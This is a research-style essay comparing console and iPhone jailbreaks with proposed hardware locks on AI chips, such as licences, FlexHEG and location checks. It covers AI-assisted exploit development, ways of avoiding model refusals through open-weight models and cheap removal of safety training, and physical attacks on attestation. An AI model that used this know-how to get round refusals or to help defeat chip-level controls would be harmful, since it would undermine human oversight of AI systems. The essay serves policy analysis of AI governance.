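The strongest evidence that AI speeds up experts comes from a Mac. In May 2026 Calif, the team that later jailbroke the iPhone 18 Pro, announced that it had taken over the kernel of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which has the same memory-tagging defence as the iPhone 17. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes Calif as saying that a researcher found the flaws on April 25 and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and write the exploit. Calif attributes the result to pairing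 the best AI models with experts, so an ordinary owner with the same AI model should not expect to do it in six days.

An agent did more of the work in Calif's *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*. The researchers already had their own code running in the television's browser, and they gave Codex that access and a working environment. They did not point it to a flaw, and it found a way to gain full control on its own. The television was an older model with outdated software, so it was an easier target than an updated console.

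AI may also help more people learn to break locks. In Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*, the writer used Claude to take apart a leaked spyware kit for iOS 17. Apple had already fixed the flaws it exploited, so this did not produce a new jailbreak. Siguza had named the loss of shared knowledge as the worst blow to iPhone jailbreaking, and a model that can explain professional exploit code might make up for some of that loss, though not all of it yet. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* reports a researcher's warning that AI still has blind spots that call for a deep understanding of the target.

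Between June and October 2026, hackers published a boot ROM exploit for the iPhone and jailbreaks for the iPhone, PlayStation 5, Switch 2 and Xbox 360. These releases are weak evidence that AI is making locks fall faster. The approaching release of *Grand Theft Auto VI* may have motivated hackers, several of the projects had been under way for a long time, and a few months is a short period to judge by. We also can't know what hackers would have published in 2026 without AI.

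### When several people find the same flaw

AI makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. Jordy reported the PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw after another researcher also found it. Both had used generative AI, according to 3DM.

This hurts hobbyists because a jailbreak usually needs several flaws to stay open at once. Suppose it needs three, and each has a 5% chance every month that somebody else reports it to the maker. The chance that all three are still unreported after six months is 0.95 to the power of 18, or about 40%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 15%, the chance that all three last six months falls to 0.85 to the power of 18, or about 5%. Hobbyists who save a jailbreak for a big game or a later update would then usually lose it, while those who publish at once would lose much less.

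Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) covers nearly 90 flaws, and the credits for five of them name what appear to be AI tools: Claude, the Chinese model GLM, Xint Code and, for two flaws, ThreatBook's XGPT. OpenAI's Codex Security appears among the additional acknowledgements. AI may have helped find more of the flaws, since Apple does not say how the other finders worked. Apple credits twenty people with reporting one kernel flaw. Some of them worked in teams, and none of them necessarily used AI, but anyone saving that flaw for a jailbreak was competing with many people who reported it to Apple.

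### What makers can do with the same models

A console maker can run these models on its software before release, with the full source code and as many runs as it will pay for. A hobbyist has only the finished program, which he may not be able to read. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think the transition may be "tumultuous".

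Finding flaws helps a maker only if it fixes them. By April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Sony is better placed to fix flaws than most of those developers, because it controls the console's software and was releasing updates every two or three weeks that autumn.

Attackers can also use updates to find flaws. On March 26, FreeBSD's developers announced a kernel flaw that a researcher had found with Claude. Calif's *MAD Bugs* records that the company asked Claude for an exploit three days later and had one in about eight hours, with Claude working unattended for much of that time. The PlayStation's kernel comes from FreeBSD, although this flaw was in file-sharing code that a console has little reason to run. Sony publishes far less about what it fixes, but hackers who can decrypt two versions of its software can compare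 them. AI is therefore likely to help owners of old, unpatched consoles sooner than owners who keep theirs up to date.

The companies that supply the models can also refuse to help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner can avoid such refusals by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The AI Security Institute tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 70 hacking tasks and found it about as good as the best models released four months earlier. Those models included Opus 4.6, which had almost always failed to turn the Firefox flaws into attacks. So refusals may delay hobbyists by some months, but not for the life of a console.

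### Why chips are different from software

The maker's advantage largely ends when it manufactures the boot ROM. Until then, it can have every available AI model examine the code, which is short (about 19 kilobytes in the Xbox One). A model might well have caught Nvidia's mistake in the original Switch, an unchecked length in a copy operation. After manufacture, the maker can't correct the boot ROM in chips it has sold, while attackers can try again with each new AI model for as long as people use the device.

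That is bad news for the makers of consoles already sold. Sony and Microsoft finished the first boot ROMs of their current consoles by 2020, and Nintendo finished the Switch 2's by 2025. None of them could have checked that code with a model as capable as those of late 2026. An attacker still has to get a readable copy of the boot ROM, which can be the hardest part, and the code may contain no usable flaw.

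Fault injection depends less on software. AI can help an attacker plan the trials, interpret measurements of the chip's power use and decide which settings to try next, but it cannot make the console restart faster. Gaasedelen's search for the right settings took up to millions of restarts. At an assumed rate of one per second, a million restarts would take about eleven and a half days. Choosing settings better might greatly reduce the number of restarts, but somebody must still open the console and attach the equipment.

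Carlini and colleagues suspect that AI will most weaken defences that work by making an attack tedious. The random pauses in the Xbox One's boot ROM are partly a defence of this kind. A correctly implemented signature check is different, because patience doesn't help an attacker forge a signature.

The cost to each owner also falls less for hardware attacks than for software attacks. If someone spends $20,000 on AI to find a software flaw and 100,000 owners use the jailbreak, the search costs 20 cents per owner. Modchip research is just as easy to share, but every owner still has to buy the chip and install it or pay someone to do so.

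## What locks exist or are proposed for AI chips, and how do they compare with a console's?

Nobody appears to sell a home AI chip that lets its maker decide which models the owner may run. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed many hardware-enabled mechanisms for data-centre chips, mostly to stop smuggling or check how companies train large models. The closest precedent on a home device is Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, and miners found a way to restore full speed within fifteen months.

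### Servers, software or chip

Many agents run on the supplier's servers. Users have only an app or a web page, so jailbreaking a phone would not give them a copy of the model. The supplier can refuse a request, replace the model at any time or close the account, much as Sony can ban a console from its online service.

An owner who runs an open-weight model on his own computer is in a much stronger position, because he can alter both the supplier's training to refuse some requests and any checks in the surrounding program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that nobody can recall or patch such a model once it is released. The owner can weaken the refusals with further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model.

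A hardware lock would have to stop an owner from running an unapproved model on the chip. A console's signature check on programs would not be enough, because a model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which a device treats as data. Apple decides which apps an iPhone owner can install, but some approved apps will load a model the owner has downloaded. A locked AI chip would need to check the weights too, perhaps by comparing their hash with a list signed by the supplier.

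That would control which model runs, but not what the owner asks it to do. The chip only multiplies numbers, and it is very hard to tell from the multiplications whether an approved model is writing an honest email or a fraudulent one. Limits on behaviour would still have to come from the model or the software around it, and the chip could only make sure that the owner had not replaced either.

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware, and most of them deal with training. A home agent only runs a finished model, which is called inference, and Ansari finds no comprehensive scheme for governing inference. Ansari also cites a warning that a computing limit low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

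### Licences that run out

Under a licensing scheme, a chip works only as long as somebody keeps renewing its permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes this to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot use an old licence again.
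3. The chip checks the signature with a public key and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation. When it reaches zero, the chip stops working.

Petrie relies on licences that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has disconnected and shielded. Nintendo has the same difficulty with a hacked Switch that stays offline. A licensed chip would have to renew its licence, perhaps every day, and the authoriser could require a security update first. Owners could then no longer refuse updates and wait, a tactic that has worked well for console jailbreakers.

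Ansari also describes a milder version from RAND, an American research institute, in which an unlicensed chip's performance falls to 1% of normal. Intel has already sold a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

Some of the parts needed to lock an AI chip already exist. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has keys fused in at the factory, checks its firmware's signature and supports attestation. Nvidia meant these features to protect cloud customers who share the same machines, and they don't protect the chip against an owner who physically tampers with it. Ansari thinks engineers could build licensing on such features fairly soon, but a version able to withstand a government would need more research.

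Licences also create a danger that console owners don't face, because every chip would stop for good if someone destroyed all the authoriser's keys. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

### Ten thousand locks in one chip

Petrie's main proposal is to repeat the licence check in thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block has its own random-number generator, signature check and allowance. It also does a small job the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when the allowance runs out.

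The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

A console hacker has to find only one way in, whereas Petrie wants an attacker to have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Suppose each attempt to glitch a block works 1% of the time, like each of the two faults used on the Xbox One. If a hacker had to glitch 10,000 independent blocks at the same instant, his chance of success would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. If he could glitch them one after another and keep each success, he would need about 100 attempts per block, or a million in all. A patient owner could manage that, but he would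 gain only as much use as a single licence allows. Petrie would also add glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance when triggered.

A mistake in the design is more worrying, because every block built to that design would share it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs in one chip, including one that uses no cryptography. Each block of this last kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser and asks for 50 of them, chosen at random, before it accepts a licence. After about 100 licences over five years, an owner who had recorded them all would know at most half of the secret bits. The owner would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which could take 2^25, or about 34 million, attempts. If the block enforces a delay of one second per attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

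Extra blocks don't help if somebody steals the authoriser's private key and issues licences to everyone. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, the signature method Sony used on the PlayStation 3. An authoriser that repeated Sony's mistake with the random number would reveal its key. To limit the damage from a theft, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

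Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once engineers add glitch detectors and hide the power fluctuations that can reveal secrets. Petrie's design has been published but not built. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and an estimate that developing them would take chip companies 18 months to four years, and then getting them into widespread use would take another four years.

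### A guard in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, concentrates the security in one place instead. Its designers, who include Petrie, would put a second chip called a guarantee processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Ansari, it would work like this:

1. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
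2. The guarantee processor compares this traffic with its rules, which might require a current licence or cap the total amount of computing.
3. If the work is within the rules, it can produce a signed record of it. If not, it can stop the chip.
4. If sensors detect that somebody is breaking into the enclosure, the guarantee processor wipes its secret keys and can burn fuses that disable the chip permanently.

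The Xbox One also has a separate security processor, but it mainly checks software before it runs, whereas a guarantee processor would monitor the computation itself. It could prove how much computing a company had used, what data the company had trained on, or under what conditions it was running a model. Proof of those running conditions comes closest to what a supplier of home agents would want.

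The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they warn that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the checking would slow the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system.

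### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to widespread use. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away. But the owner could make it seem closer by copying its signing key to a computer near the server, so the check also depends on how well the chip protects that key.

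Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

Nvidia has its own tool for tracking chip locations, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use it outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines server data with measurements of delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

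Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China. Making the checks much more accurate would be hard, because light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can easily be longer.

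| Mechanism | State in early December 2026 | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation | On sale | Data-centre chips such as the H100 |
| Location checks by software | In use, soon compulsory for some of Nvidia's customers | Data-centre chips |
| Licences enforced by firmware | Proposed, though some of the parts exist | Data-centre chips |
| FlexHEG | Early design | Data-centre chips |
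| Embedded off-switches | Published design | Data-centre chips |

In principle engineers could put any of these in a home chip, but none of the proposals is mainly about doing so.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is moving toward requiring some kind of check on exported AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, by voice vote on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

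By July, senators expected to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to a news item reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). He had not signalled support for the chip bills before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not as of December 5.

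The Chip Security Act may not lead to any new hardware lock. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, but periodic visits by an auditor would count as one. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered similar choices, including a company's certificate that it could account for its chips. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean "unannounced", so smugglers could move chips before the auditors arrive.

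None of the mechanisms the draft names would switch a chip off or restrict what it computes. The act also applies only to chips in foreign countries. As introduced, it used export categories that include a few of the fastest gaming cards, but an American running an AI agent on one at home would notice no difference.

Nvidia has opposed off-switches more strongly than location checks. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said that August that it built no off-switch or back door into its products, and that adding one would give hackers something to exploit. It also rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone remotely, arguing that the phone's owner controls that feature.

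Critics have made a similar objection to location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the features the act would require could compromise the systems that use the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

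Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful that chip tracking was feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said the company's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement eighteen days after that report.

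### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia had already restricted what owners could do with its consumer chips. In early 2021 gamers could hardly find a graphics card, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. On February 18 Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The driver, the software that operates the card, slowed it when it detected signs of Ethereum mining. To stop owners from getting around the limit by altering the driver, Nvidia made the driver, the chip and the card's firmware check one another in what a spokesman called a "secure handshake".

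The card went on sale on February 25. In mid-March, Nvidia confirmed that a test driver it had released for developers accidentally included code that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had saved copies. Their cards accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver, so nobody needed to forge a signature or find a flaw in the chip.

In May 2021 Nvidia released a revised RTX 3060 that required a newer driver, and extended its mining limit to new versions of several faster cards. In August a mining program, NBMiner, got the limited cards to about 70% of full speed. Miners could also switch to currencies that the limit did not recognise. In February 2022 somebody offered a tool that supposedly removed the limit but contained malware. Soon afterwards Lapsus$, a criminal group that had stolen data from Nvidia, demanded that the company remove the limit,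 but Nvidia kept it.

In early May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full Ethereum mining speed on most of the limited cards, a little over fourteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit in a driver released in October.

Most of the limited cards belonged to people with a strong reason to unlock them, since a card running at full speed earned about twice as much per day.

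A console's lock blocks everything its maker has not approved, whereas Nvidia's limit blocked only cryptocurrency mining. The limit had to detect mining in order to block it, so a mining program that looked different enough could get past it. A home AI chip that had to detect forbidden uses would have the same weakness. Ansari reports that programs that classify data-centre workloads have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. A chip that ran only signed models would be closer to a console, so the mining limit is weaker evidence of how long that chip's lock would last.

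### What it costs to forge a chip's word

Attestation lets a supplier serve only chips running approved software. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that could cheaply undermine it on common servers. Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, needed about $50 of equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere, each cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail also worked on servers with the newest type of memory.

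In all three cases, the attackers needed physical access to the server and control of its system software. They attacked the connection between the processor and its memory. The cheapest attack cost about what Huang estimated for a board to tap the original Xbox.

The attacks were on Intel and AMD processors, not AI chips, but in an AI server the main processor helps to verify the AI chip beside it. TEE.fail showed that keys taken from an Intel processor could be used to make AI work look protected when it was not. The H100 has its memory inside the chip package, where it is much harder to reach, while graphics cards for home use generally have separate memory chips on the board.

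Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. Ansari likewise notes that such systems are generally not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. That limit is reasonable in a guarded data centre but would make little sense for a chip in its owner's home.

A supplier can refuse a stolen key once it learns of the theft. An owner who publishes his key, or lets thousands of others use it, will probably lose the use of it soon, but one who keeps it to himself may never be noticed.

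### Where the console hobbyist fits

Ansari sorts potential attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules mostly attack firmware or look for flaws in the licence check. Well-resourced groups outside government can also glitch a chip's voltage or measure its power use, but only on selected chips. Governments can take chips apart and edit individual circuits, or plant a back door during design or manufacture. Ansari considers the back door the more serious threat because it could affect an entire production run.

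A console hobbyist usually has less money than any of these attackers, but he uses methods from the first two tiers. The Switch's boot ROM flaw was the kind of logical mistake that Ansari expects a company to exploit to avoid fees. Voltage glitching puts Gaasedelen in the second tier, and hobbyists have built the same class of attack into cheap modchips. Sorting attackers by budget would underestimate the hobbyist, whose skill and equipment place him in the second tier.

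Ansari argues that, for companies and non-state groups, a lock only has to make bypassing it more expensive than complying with it. Chen set much the same standard for the Xbox One. But hobbyists share their results, so an attack that takes the first person two years may take everyone after him an afternoon. The first person often isn't trying to save money, either.

For governments, Ansari would accept a chip that a determined attacker can open, as long as the attack leaves traces an inspector could find later. This follows the model of international nuclear inspections, which have no equivalent for chips in people's homes. Ansari also expects governments to find it impractical to open thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie's similar stated aim is to prevent a secret project with perhaps $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. Chips could meet both standards even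 if a patient individual could unlock the one he owned.

The comparison below treats the home AI chip as a product that somebody might build, with the mining limit as its only precedent.

| | Console | iPhone | Home AI chip | Data-centre AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's lock today | On every major console | On every model | None known that restricts AI models | Signed firmware, attestation and some location checks |
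| What the lock restricts, or would restrict | Games and other programs | Apps and the operating system | Models and the software around them | Firmware now; under the proposals, location and amount of use |
| Who can get at the hardware | The owner, in private | The owner, in private | The owner, in private | A company's staff, usually under supervision |
| Protection against an owner with tools | Weak on the first Switch, strong on recent Xboxes | Strong on recent models | Would depend on how much the maker spent | Limited, because makers rely on the building |
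| What happens if the owner stays offline | He keeps his jailbreak but loses online play and, in time, new games | He keeps his jailbreak but loses new features and, in time, apps | He could keep an old version, unless the chip needed a licence | The same, though customers and auditors may notice |
| Cheapest known break | A USB cable and a computer, on early Switches | A free program, on old models or old software | A leaked driver, for the mining limit | About $50 of equipment, against attestation by the server's main processor |
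| What an owner risks | A ban, or a ruined console | His data's security, or a ruined phone | Losing updates and the supplier's online services | Chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each, supply contracts and prosecution |

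## Does the record predict that people will escape chip-level control of their AI agents?

The record only partly predicts that people will escape chip-level control. If millions of people had locked AI chips at home, somebody would probably publish a way around the lock while the chips were still in use. But going by consoles and phones, only a few percent of owners would use it, and perhaps far fewer. Many people who wanted an unrestricted agent wouldn't need to break a lock, because they could run a slightly older model on a chip without one.

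### The argument

The argument from consoles to AI agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hobbyists have usually broken the locks on devices that people keep at home.
2. A locked AI chip in someone's home would be such a device.
3. So hobbyists will probably break its lock, and people will escape the limits on their agents.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about personal agents. Rohlf (2024) comes closest by comparing iPhone jailbreaks with proposed controls on AI chips, but he is writing about export controls, with a foreign government as the attacker. Applying the record to an agent at home is an untested extrapolation.

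Hackers broke eleven of the thirteen consoles with dates in Steil's table and the newer list, so the first premise is true as a count. It is a weaker guide to new devices, because hackers broke only four of the six consoles released since 2013, and one of those four took twelve years to break. The second premise describes a product that nobody appears to sell yet, so whether it is true depends on how a manufacturer would build it.

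The conclusion also combines two claims. One expert can break a lock without anyone else getting free, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One.

### Reasons to expect a break

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that anyone can build an unhackable computer, especially one that hackers physically hold. Schneier (2021) expressed this doubt in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, a comment on early progress in hacking that console. He said the lessons still applied from a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about smart cards that hold secrets their own users must not learn.

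He was right about the PlayStation 5, but the first public kernel exploit came eleven months after his post, and the first public hypervisor exploit came almost three years after the post. Even a lock that is certain to fail eventually can do most of what its maker wanted before then.

Steil's theory that hobbyists will break any lock that keeps them from running Linux may apply even better to AI chips. The equivalent of Linux would be a model of the owner's choice, and many people already want that. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Microsoft could give hobbyists a developer mode because homemade apps did not threaten the game sales it was protecting. A chipmaker can't offer them a similar mode if its lock is meant to keep unapproved models off the chip.

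Owners might also gain more from unlocking an AI agent than from unlocking a console to play free games. Chen wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than about $600. If an unrestricted agent were worth $50 a month more to its owner than a restricted one, it would be worth $1,800 more over three years, so a lock that only just met Chen's standard would be worth paying to break.

Console makers have another advantage that a chip maker might lack. As the PlayStation researchers told Help Net Security, Sony doesn't have to support all the custom hardware that people plug into PCs, so it can be stricter about which parts of the console may read its memory. If a company sold its AI chip on a card for ordinary PCs, the owner would control the rest of the computer.

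### Reasons to doubt it

The strongest counterexample is the Xbox One. No one publicly took full control of it until more than twelve years after its release, and it still has no jailbreak that ordinary owners can use. Recent iPhones are nearly as strong a counterexample. Experts break them quickly, but owners of the iPhone 16 and later models have never had a public tool to do so.

The older part of the record may also be weak evidence about new locks. Prado describes how early console makers relied on obscurity or hard-to-get parts until somebody reverse-engineered them. An AI chip designed today would start with signatures, encrypted memory and the lessons of twenty years of attacks.

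Supporters of controls on AI chips cite the iPhone as a success. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, says that mechanisms on the iPhone's chip ensure that nobody can install unauthorised apps. Rohlf notes that the report also cites the Secure Enclave, which protects the owner's data, and he agrees that it has largely held up. But he argues that anyone trying to get around export controls will invest far more than a jailbreak developer does.

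That example is also weak because jailbreaks usually leave the Secure Enclave alone and take over the main processor, which has a worse security record. A lock on AI models would likewise have to control the processor that runs the model. CNAS warns that companies do not usually design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Redundant designs such as Petrie's might resist their owners better than any console has, but nobody has built one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists resistance to physical attack as an open problem.

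Owners may also have little reason to attack a lock they seldom notice. A console's lock gets in the way of everyone who wants a free game, but the chips proposed in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) would normally run AI at full speed and slow it down only when needed. An owner whose agent handles his email and shopping might never run into such a limit.

### Servers, banks and shops

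A lock on the owner's chip matters only if the model runs there and not on the supplier's servers.

Some agents might run at home but contact the supplier for updates, a licence or help with harder questions. CNAS sketches a security module that would block a chip without current firmware or, where the rules require one, a current licence. Console owners often avoid such requirements by staying offline, and they lose little if they mainly want to play old games alone, but an agent needs an internet connection to send email or buy anything. An owner with full control could instead block only the supplier's servers and leave the agent connected to the rest of the internet. That would not work if the chip itself counted down the time left on a licence, unless the hacker had disabled the countdown too.

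Whether a freed agent could still make payments depends on what banks and shops demand. They could require attestation, which is proof of what software a device is running, as some Android apps already do. But the agent could use an ordinary web browser logged in to its owner's account, and it would look to the bank like a customer at a PC. To block it, the bank would have to reject every computer that can't provide this proof, including many that belong to honest customers. It would be easier to have the owner approve large payments on his phone, but that would do little to stop a freed agent whose owner was cooperating.

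Services built for agents could be stricter and require attestation from the start, since they have few existing customers to lose. If people's agents came to do most of their business with other agents, few of those might deal with a freed agent, which would be a harsher penalty than a ban from online games.

These checks mostly affect owners who want a more useful assistant, because someone who wants an agent to write malware or fake reviews doesn't need a bank to trust it.

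### Whether one break serves everyone

Rohlf argues that the resources needed for an attack should rise in proportion to the number of chips the attacker wants to unlock. He contrasts a memory flaw shared by every chip, which one person can find and everyone can use, with a secret key that each chip derives from tiny variations in its manufacture. An attacker may need custom hardware to extract such a key, and then has to start again on the next chip. The original Switch was close to the first case, and the Xbox One is closer to the second, since each owner would have to open his console and solder wires to it.

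AI chips have a weakness that consoles mostly lack. If the supplier sends its model to people's homes, the lock has to keep the model secret as well as control what runs. An attack as slow and awkward as Gaasedelen's would barely affect Microsoft's sales, but an expert who used a similar attack to extract the weights from one AI chip could publish them. Anyone with enough memory could then run the model on unlocked hardware.

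A supplier could limit the damage by keeping its best models on its servers and sending out only those it could accept losing. Owners would then have less to gain by breaking the chip. The servers would enforce the limits on the best agents, so the record of consoles would have little bearing on them.

### Whether states would punish it more than piracy

A government that considered unrestricted agents dangerous could punish people who freed them more severely than it punishes pirates. The best-known console cases targeted people who sold or published hacks, such as Bowser and Hotz. Longer sentences would probably drive out more commercial sellers and discourage some of the people who publish hacks for free.

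Punishing owners would be harder, because nobody outside the house can easily see which model a chip is running. Some of the laws that Gomes lists, such as liability for businesses that deploy modified models and criminal charges for large-scale misuse, would apply only after harm had been done or was foreseeable. These laws give a careful owner no reason to keep the lock. They may not deter criminals much either, since somebody planning a serious fraud already risks prison for it.

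So harsh laws would probably deter casual jailbreakers more than dangerous ones. They might also lead hackers to keep their methods private, which would make the locks look stronger than they are.

### How long the lock has to hold

An AI lock might need to last a much shorter time than a console's, which has to protect game sales for many years. If the AI lock's purpose is to stop people from using one powerful model without safeguards, it matters only until they can download another model that is about as good. Recently, that wait has been between two and ten months, depending on the measure. All six of the newer consoles went more than a year before anyone publicly took full control of them, so a well-made AI lock could plausibly last until a comparable model is available.

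But a lock that only has to hold for a few months also achieves less, because it only delays access to one level of ability, and the supplier has to start again with the next model. A lock meant to keep all unapproved models off a chip has to last for the chip's whole life, because an owner who broke it in the fourth year could immediately run the best open model of that year.

### The way out that needs no break

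Gomes notes that people can already run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, where a cloud company can't monitor them. Removing a model's safety training is also cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers did it with ten examples for less than $0.20.

Rohlf thinks controls on chips offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because people will otherwise use the chips that don't. Even if every new chip had a lock starting tomorrow, older chips without one would keep working for years.

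How much an owner gives up this way depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's test score. On December 3 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

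Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

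| Comparison | Date | How far behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open model (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open models, on average (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models on private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Open models that fit on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

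The smallest gap does not apply to most people's homes, because the model is far too big to run there. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로*). Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. A top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so an owner would need 44 of them. At the 2025 price given by Epoch AI, just under $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost about $110,000. The owner could instead pay a company to run the model, at $2.11 per task according to 송, but the company could then see his requests and set its own limits.

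The last row of the table is closer to what an individual could do at home. It is also the oldest figure, and Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers often optimise small models for particular tests. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), who runs a small software business, reports that his professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months. He still couldn't trust the models on it to work unsupervised, because they got stuck in endless loops and made things up, especially when he compressed them to fit a consumer card. Since the main attraction of an agent is that it works unsupervised, someone who wants one may be further behind than the tests suggest.

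A forecast by Ahmad Osman supports that. He predicted at a 2026 conference that a single RTX 5090 would, in about 18 months, run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which was then among the largest open models (AI Engineer, 2026). The AI Security Institute had found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best models at hacking. Adding the two periods gives a lag of about 22 months for a single card, though Osman called his estimate conservative.

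An ordinary owner can escape chip-level control today by buying a graphics card and running an open model, if he accepts an agent perhaps one or two years out of date. He also needs developers to keep releasing open models. If they stopped, these models would fall further behind every month, and breaking the locked chip would become more attractive.

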